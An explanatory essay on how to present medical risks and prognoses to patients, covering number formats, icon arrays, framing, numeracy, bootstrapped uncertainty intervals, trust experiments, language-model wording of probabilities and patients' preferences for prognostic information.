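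Software that reports a risk as 17.391% instead of 17% makes the number harder for patients to remember and no more useful to them. In one large experiment, people remembered a cancer risk best as a whole number, and their recall got worse with each added decimal place, up to three.

The choice between 17% and 17 in 100 may matter less than the words around it. *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a woman whose doctor tells her that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. She may think that something will go wrong in 30% of her own sexual encounters, but the doctor means that at least 30% of patients who take the drug have a problem. "Of 100 people who take this drug, 30 to 50 have a sexual problem" prevents this mistake by making clear who the 100 are. A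 risk of death also needs a time period. People tend to overlook it, so the same person's risk looks worse when given over ten years than over one.

People can remember a format well and still be misled by it. Some calculators express the risk of heart disease as a "heart age", so a 50-year-old woman might learn that her heart age is 60. Bonner and colleagues describe an experiment in which people remembered their heart age better than a five-year percentage risk. But the participants also found heart age less credible, and those at low risk came away thinking their risk was higher than it was. Different calculators can also give the same person a heart age above or below her real age.

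### Pictures, stories and framing

An icon array for the flagged woman would show 100 figures, with the 17 who die coloured in. A foreground-only array leaves out the other 83, so she sees only the people who die. This makes the risk seem larger than a full array or the number alone does. There is weaker evidence that adding a foreground-only array to a number makes questions about the risk harder to answer.

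A full icon array tends to make a risk seem smaller when it replaces a number. When it accompanies a count out of 100, it doesn't appear to change how large the risk seems or how much people worry. It also helps people with some calculations, so there is reason to show both. Designers sometimes scatter the coloured figures to show that nobody knows who will get the illness. Scattering makes it harder to see which of two risks is larger, and in most experiments it didn't change how large a risk seemed.

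Stories affect people more than pictures do, and their effect is harder to control. Ancker and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence that anecdotes change both how large a risk seems and what people do or intend to do. Only two other techniques, "1 in X" and framing, had evidence that strong for an effect on behaviour. It is less clear whether stories make people understand the numbers less well. In one experiment, people answered questions about a risk less accurately when the share of stories with a bad outcome didn't match the real share, but another experiment found no effect. A hospital that wanted to be even-handed might print one story about a flagged patient who died and one about a flagged patient who lived, which would suggest that half of flagged patients survive, when about five in six do.

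Framing means describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. In the standard experiment, a deadly disease threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose the certain option when the programmes are described in terms of lives saved. More people gamble when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying for certain or a two-thirds chance that all 600 die. Ancker and colleagues rate this evidence as moderate.

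Framing can also affect accuracy. People shown survival curves, which plot the share of patients still alive over time, are better at picking the treatment with the higher survival than people shown the equivalent curves for deaths. But telling a patient only that "83 in 100 are alive after a year", without adding that "17 in 100 die", steers her. Giving her both figures is clumsy but fair, and Bonner and colleagues recommend showing both kinds of curve for the same reason.

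Moving graphics have done surprisingly badly. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) identifies 24 experiments with animated or interactive graphics among 181 on graphics for health risks. Some tried to let people experience a probability, for example with an electronic spinner divided into the possible results of a treatment, which patients could spin as often as they liked. Others moved the figures in an icon array around to convey randomness, or revealed a few at a time to avoid overloading the reader. A few had people draw the graph themselves.

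None of these approaches clearly beat a still picture. People who drew their own graphs were worse at choosing the better treatment, and one of the reviewers had already called that graphic "cool but counterproductive". Some animations beat plain numbers on problems like the 1,000-patient example, but the people given numbers had no picture, so a printed one might have worked just as well. The reviewers acknowledge that better animations may not have been tested. For now, a printed grid is probably as good a choice as anything on a screen, and patients without a computer can use it.

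### Readers who struggle with numbers

Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, varies a great deal. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, estimates that 19% of adults across 23 of its members are at or below the lowest level of its numeracy scale, according to Bonner and colleagues. These adults can count, sort and do basic arithmetic, but little more. People with low numeracy tend to overestimate risks and are more easily swayed by framing, mood and labels. They are also more likely to notice the 40 deaths and ignore the 230 flagged patients.

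People who lack confidence with numbers also understand them less well and make worse choices, and greater skill seems to improve health decisions mainly for people confident enough to use it. Doctors can't always make up for a patient's lack of skill or confidence. They are generally more numerate than the public, but the few studies of doctors, most of them small, suggest that a substantial proportion lack numerical skills or misunderstand important statistical ideas in medicine. The doctor explaining an alert may therefore have made the 80% mistake too.

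Bonner and colleagues wrote their guidance for the International Patient Decision Aid Standards, a collaboration that sets out how to design the leaflets and web tools patients use to choose between treatments. They advise designers to:

- Give numbers instead of relying on words alone.
- State the time period and whom the risk applies to.
- Use one denominator and one format throughout, and avoid "1 in X".
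- Do the arithmetic for the reader.
- Help the reader see whether a number is good or bad.
- Test the result on the people who will use it.

They are more cautious about ranges around an estimate, which patients may find confusing or upsetting.

This was nine experts' reading of the research, not a systematic review. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues later compared 35 recommendations from the standards' papers on probabilities with the evidence from Making Numbers Meaningful and found no contradictions. The evidence strongly supported using full icon arrays and common denominators, and avoiding "1 in X". It also strongly supported the finding that relative comparisons, such as saying a lower threshold "halves missed deaths", make an effect seem larger. Evidence was more limited for labels that tell people what a number means.

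That gap matters because an AI alert is a label. People with low numeracy may need someone to tell them whether 17% is high, but the answer can influence them more than the number does. Bonner and colleagues cite research in which calling a test result "positive" or "abnormal" changed people's perceptions and intentions more than the numerical result did. In another experiment, people who heard that their risk of breast cancer was above average were more inclined to choose preventive treatment than people who heard that theirs was lower, although both groups had the same risk.

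It is fair to call the flagged woman "high risk" compared with other patients, since her risk is more than three times the average, but the label is misleading as a forecast because she is much more likely to live through the year than to die. The hospital could tell her, "Your risk is higher than most patients', and about 83 of 100 people flagged like you are alive a year later."

### When a language model chooses the words

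Hospitals could have a large language model write sentences like that, as the Swedish heart-failure prototype does for clinicians. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models could choose suitable words for a prediction. The researchers simulated 100 predictions that varied in how likely the event was and how certain the prediction was. For each prediction, a model read 100 sampled probabilities and chose one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty. The researchers repeated this in six settings, including cancer, floods and restaurant recommendations.

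They scored the models from 0 to 1 on consistency, which meant choosing the same phrase whenever the input was the same, and on what they called calibration, which meant choosing stronger phrases for higher values. In medicine, calibration usually means agreement between predicted and observed rates, which is a stricter test.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best of the nine models. It was perfectly consistent and scored 0.96 for calibration on likelihood. Its phrases differed from the meanings experts give them by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with 24 to 41 for most of the other models. Several of those were small models that a hospital could run on its own computers. All nine tended to overstate how likely the event was, although GPT-5.4 barely did.

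Describing uncertainty was much harder. No model scored above 0.40 on the main measure. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 when the researchers measured the spread of the predictions differently. The models kept using phrases like "somewhat certain", whatever the data showed. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help, so they seem to struggle with finding the words rather than reading the numbers. Newer models may do better, and the test made models choose from set phrases, whereas a chatbot would write paragraphs.

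Even with better models, patients may not understand words as the experts intended, which is the main objection to using them. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) reviewed ten randomised trials of written information about side effects. People thought the risks were higher when the text used words than when it used numbers, and common phrases led them to overestimate the true risk. Words are also less precise than numbers, since "unlikely" could describe both the 17% risk at the hospital's original threshold and the 11% risk at the lower one. A simple solution is to have the prediction model supply the number and the language model write only the explanation around it. But some studies suggest that people overestimate risks when words and numbers appear together, so someone should test the finished text on patients.

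No patients took part in the language-model study. *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (Ngai, Bradbury and Homm, 2026) did test a risk model with laypeople, but only 15. Most had scientific or technical backgrounds, and the researchers recruited them through their own contacts. Participants explored a web page that showed an estimated risk of type 2 diabetes, the population average and the factors behind the estimate. They could change the age, weight and smoking status and see how the estimated risk changed. The data came from a sample patient, and participants had to imagine that the results were their own.

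The researchers compared how well nine participants thought they understood the page with how well they explained it in interviews. Six explained the risk display better than they had expected to, and eight did so for the adjustable controls. One participant understood far less than he or she believed. The results are mildly encouraging, but they can't show that the controls helped, because nobody saw a version without them.

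The participants' difficulties are more informative than their scores. One didn't know that "T2D" meant type 2 diabetes. Another couldn't tell whether the percentage covered the next ten years or a whole lifetime, and no chart can make up for not knowing that. Some noticed that the estimated risk could rise when they lowered the weight. The page changed the weight but left related measurements such as cholesterol the same, so the inputs could describe a patient unlike any in the training data. To the participants, the model seemed wrong, and one would have trusted it more if it had behaved as expected.

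Ngai and colleagues also warn that some people may find "false alarms" and "missed cases" hard to understand. A patient might reasonably think that a false alarm means she was never seriously ill. It would be safer to tell her that the alert flagged 230 patients and 190 of them were alive a year later.

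## Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

A hospital that tells a patient her risk is 17% might have told her 10% or 30% if it had built its model from other patients or other measurements. Doctors are often reluctant to say so, because they fear confusing patients or losing their trust. Experiments suggest that giving a numerical range reduces trust only slightly, at least when the number is a public statistic, and that vague caveats reduce it more.

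### Why a calibrated model can be unsure about one person

Suppose 400 patients divide evenly by age and by the result of a blood test, and 80 of them die within a year.

| | High blood test | Normal blood test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 44 of 100 die | 16 of 100 die | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Younger | 16 of 100 die | 4 of 100 die | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Total | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

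Two perfectly calibrated models can give the same patient different risks. For example, one model might use only age and give every older patient a 30% risk, while another uses only a blood test and gives everyone with a normal result a 10% risk. An older patient with a normal result would get both estimates. A model that used both facts would give her 16%, and adding a third fact could change the estimate again.

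Calibration compares averages across groups, so it cannot reveal this kind of disagreement. In the ovarian-tumour study by Barreñada and colleagues, the threshold for recommending surgery was a 10% risk. When the models differed only in which 400 patients they were trained on, an average of 6% of them gave a different recommendation from the majority for a given woman. With 10,000 patients, that fell to 1%. But when the method, the measurements and the hospital also varied, the figure was 12% with 400 patients and still 11% with 10,000.

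### How bootstrapping gives an interval

The heart-attack patient described by Riley and colleagues had an estimated 24% risk of dying within 30 days, but the interval ran from about 8% to 58%. Only 35 of the 500 patients behind the model had died. Ideally, researchers would find out how far the estimate could move by recruiting another 500 patients, building a new model, and doing this thousands of times. Nobody can afford to, so they imitate it with the patients they have. This is called bootstrapping:

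1. Draw 500 patients at random from the original 500, putting each one back before the next draw. Some patients turn up two or three times and more than a third don't turn up at all.
2. Build the model again from scratch on this new sample, including any step that selects the predictors.
3. Use the new model to estimate the same person's risk.
4. Repeat many times. Riley and colleagues built 10,000 models.
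5. Put the estimates in order and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

The interval is wide here because the model was trained on so few deaths. One sample might contain 25 deaths and another 45, and the models built on them can give quite different estimates for the same patient. Riley and colleagues also built a model on all 40,830 patients in the dataset, including 2,851 who died, and its estimates for the same people were far more stable.

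The 10,000 estimates also show how secure a decision is. If treatment starts at a risk of 5%, and 60% of a patient's estimates fall below that and 40% above, it may be worth doing another test before deciding.

Most published tools give only the single estimate, so a hospital that adopts one usually can't repeat the bootstrapping. It can instead check what happened to its own patients who received similar estimates. In a check of one breast-cancer model, patients with an estimated 20% risk of recurrence had an actual risk somewhere between about 25% and 45%. The gap could be due to chance, or the model may have been underestimating the risk.

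Because all 10,000 models use the same method and records, the interval still leaves out most of the disagreement that Barreñada and colleagues found.

### An uncertain estimate and an uncertain future

Suppose two patients both have an estimated 24% risk of dying within a month, but the interval is 22% to 26% for one and 8% to 58% for the other. As far as anyone can tell, they are equally likely to die. More data could narrow the second patient's interval, but neither patient would learn from it whether she will die. The wide interval gives the second patient a reason to ask for another test or put off a decision she can't reverse, but not to be more frightened than the first.

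Patients could understandably confuse a risk with the uncertainty about its estimate. People seem to distinguish intuitively between facts they don't know and events that haven't happened yet, but a personal risk involves both. It is an imperfectly known fact about a group, which the patient hears as a forecast about herself. The phrase "24%, with a range from 8% to 58%" also contains three percentages without explaining that the first is the estimated risk and the other two show how uncertain that estimate is.

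Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns suggest in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* that people can treat a confidence interval as the distance between the best and worst cases. They admit that this isn't correct, but it works reasonably well for the effectiveness of a vaccine. It makes matters worse for the heart-attack patient, because his best case is that he lives and his worst is that he dies, and neither is in the interval. He also can't learn from the outcome whether his risk was 8% or 58%, since people with either risk can live or die.

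Riley and colleagues point out that a count out of 100 already expresses uncertainty, and that adding uncertainty about the count itself may complicate the conversation for no benefit. A doctor who wants to add it could state the two separately: "About 24 of 100 people like you die within a month. We have studied few people like you, so the true number could be as low as 8 or as high as 58."

### Ranges cost less than vague caveats

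The main experiments on trust come from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

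The table pools results from the four online experiments. Effects are in standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

| Compared with giving the estimate alone | Adding a range | Adding a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.55 means that roughly 71% of the people who saw no caveat trusted the number more than the average person who saw one. For the range, the figure is about 56%, and 50% would mean no effect. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the number.

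In the third experiment, the effect on trust depended on how the uncertainty was worded. Writing "an estimated 116,000" did not change trust, but it failed to convey that the number was uncertain. Writing "116,000 (±99,000)" lowered trust in the number, while giving the same limits as a range, from 17,000 to 215,000, did not. The fourth experiment used figures on migration, a more divisive subject. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else.

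Readers on the BBC site saw a real article about a rise in unemployment to 3.9%. Some versions called the figure "estimated", and some of those also gave a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted the number, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range from 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. The range had no significant effect on trust in the source, but the caveat lowered it by 0.12 points.

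Their second study is closer to a prognosis, because half of its 2,309 British participants read a forecast of deaths. The forecast was 591 deaths a day for the coming week, and some participants also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. Across the forecast and a similar figure for the previous week, giving a range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source. Caveats again lowered trust in the number, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but not in the source.

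These results are reassuring, but some people may have kept their trust because the range made little impression on them. In the second study, people who saw a range rated the number as no more uncertain than people who saw none did. In one of the earlier experiments, halving or doubling the width of the range made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people who take in the range could sensibly trust the number somewhat less. An honest communicator should hope to preserve trust in the source.

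Later evidence on that outcome mostly agrees. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which reported no effect, and found no overall effect. Kerr and colleagues cite an exception, an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports another, from trials about wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. Adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made the information seem less trustworthy in Norway, though the drop in the United States was smaller and could have been due to chance.

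An average close to zero can also hide opposite reactions. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, studies of environmental risk found that ranges made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants, and dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%. Prior beliefs may explain some of these differences, despite the migration result. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, expected uncertainty to reduce trust more among people who already agreed with the evidence. If that holds in a clinic, a patient who is already sure that chemotherapy will help her may trust her doctor less for admitting uncertainty.

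Most of these experiments measured trust within minutes, before anyone could discover that the estimate was wrong. Stedtnitz and colleagues gave 2,165 British adults an estimate of how safe or effective an imaginary COVID-19 vaccine was, with or without an interval, and later told them the results, which were at the bad end of the interval. At first, the interval did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen the interval were more willing to have the vaccine than people who had seen only the estimate. The difference for safety was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

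A doctor who says only "70%" takes a similar risk. If a later scan lowers the figure to 50%, the patient may wonder why nobody warned her that it could change.

### From public statistics to a personal risk of death

A patient may have to choose an operation based on the number and needs to keep trusting the doctor who gave it to her, whereas someone reading about unemployment usually has nothing to decide and will never meet the statistician. The patient's interval may also be much wider. The BBC's range extended 0.2 percentage points either side of the estimate, while the heart-attack patient's spanned 50 points. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a Canadian overview, notes that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones.

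The study closest to a real consultation is *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* (Recchia, Moser and Freeman, 2024). Participants imagined that they had kidney cancer and had to choose between monitoring and having part of the kidney removed. An online tool, modelled on one that doctors and patients already use for breast cancer, showed the likely results of each option. Some of the 1,777 people in the first experiment also read that the true benefits to them might be higher or lower because other factors matter. Others read that the tool was less well tested for people like them.

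Neither caveat affected people's trust in the tool, its numbers or the algorithm behind them, or their confidence in their decision. This is a better result for verbal caveats than the experiments on public statistics would suggest. The reason may be that these caveats gave a reason for the uncertainty, while the earlier ones said only that the figure could be wrong. But participants saw the tool once and answered the questions afterwards, so some may have overlooked a one-sentence caveat.

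People who imagine being patients may also respond differently from real patients. The more hypothetical the situation felt to participants, the less they trusted the tool, and this mattered far more to their trust than the caveats did. Caveats could affect people who really have cancer more or less than they affected these participants.

Education may matter too. In one focus-group study, women looked at a graph of how much mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer. Those in the less-educated groups found its confidence interval confusing and trusted the information less, while those in the better-educated groups generally wanted patients to see the interval. The groups were small, but they suggest that a range that lowers trust only a little on average may lower it more among patients who already find numbers hard.

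### Known risks and vague ones

Suppose you can win money by drawing a red ball from one of two urns. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second also holds 100 red and black balls, but you don't know how many are red. Many people prefer the first urn, and they still prefer it if the winning colour changes to black, so the reason can't just be that they think the second holds fewer red balls. This dislike of unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. Kerr and colleagues suggest that it may explain why a vague caveat reduces trust more than a range does, since a range at least puts limits on the unknown.

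In medicine, showing uncertainty could change what people choose. For example, an established operation might have a 30% risk of death, known from thousands of patients, while a newer one has an estimated risk of 25%, with an interval from 10% to 45%. A patient who wants only the best chance of surviving should pick the newer operation. An ambiguity-averse patient, who prefers known risks to uncertain ones, may pick the older one, and showing her the interval makes that more likely. Her choice isn't necessarily a mistake, since she may reasonably suspect that early results make a new operation look safer than it is.

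Evidence is mixed on whether giving numerical ranges reduces trust. The vaccine experiment found no drop in willingness to vaccinate. In the trials about protective glasses, showing a margin of error made people less likely to say they would wear them. This may not reflect lost trust, since it is reasonable to be less keen on a precaution that may not work.

Disagreement between sources seems to put people off more than vagueness does. *Conflictive Uncertainty* reports an experiment about the effectiveness of a medicine, in which people found sources who contradicted each other less credible than sources whose information was merely ambiguous, by about half a standard deviation. The gap was almost as large when the sources were doctors. Showing a patient that one good prediction model gives her 10% and another gives her 30% would reveal the uncertainty that a bootstrap interval leaves out,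 but in the form that people seem to like least.

### Warnings and intervals on AI predictions

Chatbots usually carry a short warning that they can make mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether fuller warnings work better for health questions. They divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group saw only the usual warning at the bottom of the screen. The other four first read a series of cards, each describing a risk of language models, with an example of a bad answer and an explanation of what was wrong with it. The risks were either general or specific to health, and two of these four groups also read about how language models produce such errors. Everyone then viewed the same five scripted chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

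Average trust in AI for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the usual line and 2.73 with the cards, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones, but it was unclear whether explaining the errors lowered it further. People's confidence about when to rely on a chatbot did not rise with the cards. It averaged 3.97 with the usual line and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could easily be chance. Many participants wrote that they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how.

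Trust fell about three times as much as the average fall van der Bles and colleagues found when a range was added to an estimate, although some of their other numerical formats produced falls closer to this size. A large fall is not surprising, since the cards showed people a series of failures, while a range only qualifies a single number. The fall may also have been justified. Among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards brought the trust of the least informed closer to that of better-informed people. Only participants with more knowledge of AI became more confident after reading the cards. These comparisons between groups were exploratory, and the knowledge test had only two questions.

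A confidence score attached to each prediction is closer to an interval. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested such scores in a system for breast-cancer care. A low score reduced users' trust compared with no score, while a high score did not significantly increase it. Lower trust is the right response to a low score if the score is accurate. But the system was for clinicians, who, unlike most patients, can look at the scan themselves.

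Very few experiments have given patients an AI estimate of their own risk with and without a numerical interval, and none of the studies described here did. Recchia and colleagues came closest, but they used verbal caveats and imaginary patients. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether an interval would lead a seriously ill person to trust her doctor less or choose differently.

Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024), in *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, propose explaining uncertainty to patients in words. They illustrate the need with a simple model of heart disease that is right for 92% of people. It classes two patients as low risk, one based on 1,519 similar people and the other based on 19. The 92% applies to the whole model, so the second patient can't learn from it how little evidence there is about people like him.

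Sivaprasad and Reiter's main case is an online tool that predicts the chance of having a baby through IVF. The tool was trained on data from 113,873 women and gives results such as "35.04%", followed by an explanation that about 35 of 100 couples would have a baby. Of 37 patients who sent feedback, 24% said they did not understand what their results meant. Sivaprasad and Reiter planned to add a written explanation that takes account of how confident each prediction is, and to test whether patients understand it instead of only asking whether they like it, but had not yet tried it on patients. The experiments on public statistics suggest keeping a numerical range in the text, because expressing confidence only in words could reduce trust more.

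The most common question in the feedback was whether the prediction still applied to someone with a characteristic the tool didn't cover. The tool uses British records from 1999 to 2008 and doesn't account for smoking or body mass index, both of which affect fertility. Bootstrapping those records could give a smoker a narrow interval around 35%, but she would still need to know that the estimate leaves out her smoking.

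## What seriously ill people want to hear about their prognosis

Most seriously ill people want to hear something about how long they are likely to live. Fewer want a number, and many want to hear it later than their doctors could tell them. The research supports letting patients decide how quickly they are told, but not withholding a prognosis on the assumption that they couldn't cope with it.

### How many want to know, and how many want a number

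For *Head and neck cancer patients' preferences for individualized prognostic information* (2020), Hoesseini, Dronkers and colleagues asked 21 patients in Rotterdam how important it was to receive information about their life expectancy. Thirteen said "very important" and the other eight said "somewhat important". But only some wanted figures. Most would have found it reassuring enough to hear that the cancer was curable.

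Participants were evenly split on whether they wanted figures if the prognosis was fairly good. When they imagined a poor one, they strongly preferred figures, because they would have to decide whether another round of treatment was worth what it would put them through. This counts against the view that doctors should be most careful with numbers when the numbers are bad.

However, these patients had finished treatment 6 to 18 months earlier, and the study had excluded anyone whose cancer might have returned. People whose cancer has come back may feel differently. In *Perspectives of Patients With Relapsed and Refractory Acute Myeloid Leukemia*, most participants preferred to live in the present and were not ready to discuss their prognosis until treatment was no longer viable and they had little time left. People may therefore be poor at predicting what they will want to hear.

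Doctors often tell patients less about their prognosis than the patients want to know. *Design of an interface to communicate artificial intelligence-based prognosis* (Staes, Beck and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which only 55% of patients who wanted prognostic information received it. In an earlier study by the Rotterdam team, doctors gave figures in 6% of consultations. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* cites a 2012 survey of people with advanced lung or bowel cancer, which found that prognosis first came up about a month before death.

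Many patients are also more optimistic than their doctors. *Prognostic Awareness and Discussions of Incurability* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than half of patients with advanced cancer accurately understood their prognosis. In a study of older adults with leukaemia reported by AJMC (2026), a managed care news site, oncologists predicted a decline within six months or a year in more than half of their ratings, while patients did so in 16–20% of theirs.

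Some of this gap may be hope rather than ignorance. *Navigating and Communicating about Serious Illness and End of Life* (Jackson, 2024) describes a man whose oncologist has told him more than once that he may have only a few months to live. He still says he hopes to live several more years, and he feels that the oncologist is giving up on him. A questionnaire might record that he doesn't understand his prognosis, when he may understand it and hope that it is wrong.

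### One group's reactions to a survival model

Hoesseini and colleagues held five focus groups with the patients and 19 caregivers. They showed participants an invented patient's results from OncologIQ, a model that estimates the chance of being alive one to ten years after a diagnosis of head and neck cancer. The model uses the tumour's site and stage and the patient's age, sex and other illnesses.

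Some people in the first group took "5-year survival" to mean that they had only five years left to live, and others confused it with the five years of check-ups after a diagnosis. The researchers introduced the idea more slowly in later groups, and the guideline they wrote for doctors advises against using the phrase. Most patients still thought five years was the right period to ask about, finding two years too short and ten too far ahead.

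Patients preferred a pie chart to the other pictures. Both patients and caregivers found a diagram of 100 people too confronting, although that format does well in experiments on understanding. Hoesseini and colleagues asked which chart people liked but didn't test how well they understood each one, so the finding supports offering a choice of pictures rather than dropping the diagram.

Some patients liked the model because the estimate seemed to be about them, and others disliked it for the same reason. One said that being part of "the big group" left more possibilities open. That is a sensible way to feel about a vague prognosis, and a more accurate model would take that feeling away. Another patient thought the estimate was unreliable because it ignored smoking, drinking and exercise. Several people wanted to know about quality of life as well as survival. Caregivers in three of the groups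 worried that insurers would see the estimate and raise premiums.

Participants thought the doctor should raise the subject of prognosis, but not in the same appointment as the diagnosis, and let the patient decide whether to discuss it further. They suggested that a specialised nurse could explain the figures and that patients should be able to look them up in an online portal.

These people had a reasonable hope of cure, and 19 of the 21 had partners. Hoesseini and colleagues warn against applying the results to incurable illness.

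### Readiness comes and goes

An online portal would suit someone who has decided she wants to know her prognosis, but many patients don't decide once and for all. *Navigating Prognostic Dialogue During Serious Illness Conversations* (Myrhøj, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed recordings of 25 conversations in Danish hospitals between people with blood cancer, their caregivers, and doctors and nurses. The patients' median age was 73, and most were having treatment for a relapse.

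*Uncertainty may be the key to difficult conversations about blood cancer* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a man who avoids a question about the future by talking to his daughter about the summer holidays. A few minutes later, he himself asks whether the disease might suddenly start to progress. Other patients changed the subject or asked about their next blood test when the conversation got too close to how long they might live. The clinicians treated these as signs to back off for a while, and went further when the patient seemed ready.

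Doctors in this field often put off discussing a prognosis because new treatments keep changing the outlook. In the recordings, though, the uncertainty helped everyone talk about the hopeful and grim possibilities together. Myrhøj and colleagues call the aim "double awareness", which means preparing for death while continuing to live a life that matters to you.

All the clinicians had trained for these conversations and had time set aside for them, and the researchers chose 25 of the 75 recordings for variety. The study therefore shows how such conversations can go under good conditions. It had no comparison group, but it comes from an ongoing randomised trial that is expected to include about 400 patients and will measure their quality of life.

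Older people with kidney disease also differ in whether they want to hear a prognosis and whether they want to hear it early or late, so a doctor can't infer a patient's preference from the diagnosis. *Navigating prognostic uncertainty with H.O.P.E* found this disagreement in 28 interviews with people aged 66 to 90.

### Which ways of speaking help

The broadest evidence comes from Etkind, Weetman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness*. They carried out a realist review, which asks how something works, for whom and in what circumstances, instead of calculating an average effect. It covers 205 publications, about half of which collected their own data, from 46,579 participants in total. The researchers drew out 52 statements linking a circumstance to a reaction and a result. The main practical ones come to something like this:

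| Circumstance | What tends to help | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can say how long the patient has | Explaining why, and giving a rough span such as "months rather than years" or several possible futures | Saying only "I don't know", or sounding certain |
| The patient hasn't said how much she wants to hear | Asking what she already understands, telling her a little, then checking what she took in | Doctor, patient and family each wait for someone else to begin |
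| The patient could die soon but might not | Plain words, such as "sick enough to die" | Jargon and euphemism |
| The patient prefers things vague, or comes from a culture where people speak of death indirectly | Less explicit language | Blunt statistics, or guessing her wishes from her background |
| The family asks the doctor not to tell her | Separate conversations, guided by what the patient wants | Letting the family's wishes replace hers |
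| The conversation is ending | Turning to what doctors can control, such as pain, and promising continued care | Leaving her with the uncertainty and nothing else |

It also helps if the doctor knows the patient well. A few studies suggest that older, less educated and more anxious patients are less likely to want a prognosis, but doctors and relatives often guess wrongly about what a particular patient wants.

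Etkind and colleagues found no single method that worked for everyone, although patients usually welcomed openness. Their review has more evidence on why a conversation might go badly than on how much a given phrase helps. Of the 205 publications, they rated 82 as highly rigorous and 47 as weak. Another 71 were themselves reviews, so a recommendation that appears many times may rest on fewer original studies. Most of the research came from Europe and the English-speaking countries, and little of it covered how to convey an uncertain prognosis in writing, as a portal or an automatically generated letter would have to do.

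### Best case, worst case and most likely case

Doctors can use the Best Case/Worst Case method to talk about several possible futures. *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease* describes how the doctor draws two treatment options and tells a short story about the best, worst and most likely outcome of each. For example, an 82-year-old woman with failing kidneys who has to decide whether to start dialysis would hear three stories about starting it and three about not starting it.

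1. Her doctor draws two vertical lines on a sheet of paper, one for dialysis and one for treating her symptoms without it.
2. At the top of the dialysis line he puts the best case. She travels to the clinic three times a week and comes home tired, but lives for three more years and sees her grandson finish school.
3. At the bottom he puts the worst case, in which she has complications soon after starting and dies in hospital within weeks.
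4. He marks the most likely case in between. She lives for about a year, with several hospital stays, and needs more and more help.
5. He does the same for the other line. At best she has a good year at home. At worst she dies within weeks, short of breath. Most likely she lives for some months, mostly at home, and sleeps more as time passes.
6. He asks what she makes of these stories and what matters most to her, and recommends the option that fits her answer.

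She has heard no percentages, but she has learned that dialysis would probably help her live longer and that she would spend less of her time at home. A survival estimate alone would not have included the effect on her time at home.

Unlike numbers, this method can make similar risks sound very different. If 55 of 100 people like her die within a year, the most likely story ends in death, but if 45 do, it ends with her alive. She may also cling to a best case that happens to 1 patient in 100. If she wants to know the odds, the doctor could prevent this by adding "about 1 in 100 people do this well." The most likely story also depends on his judgment, and doctors commonly overestimate survival. A well-calibrated model could help him choose that story, even if he never mentions the score.

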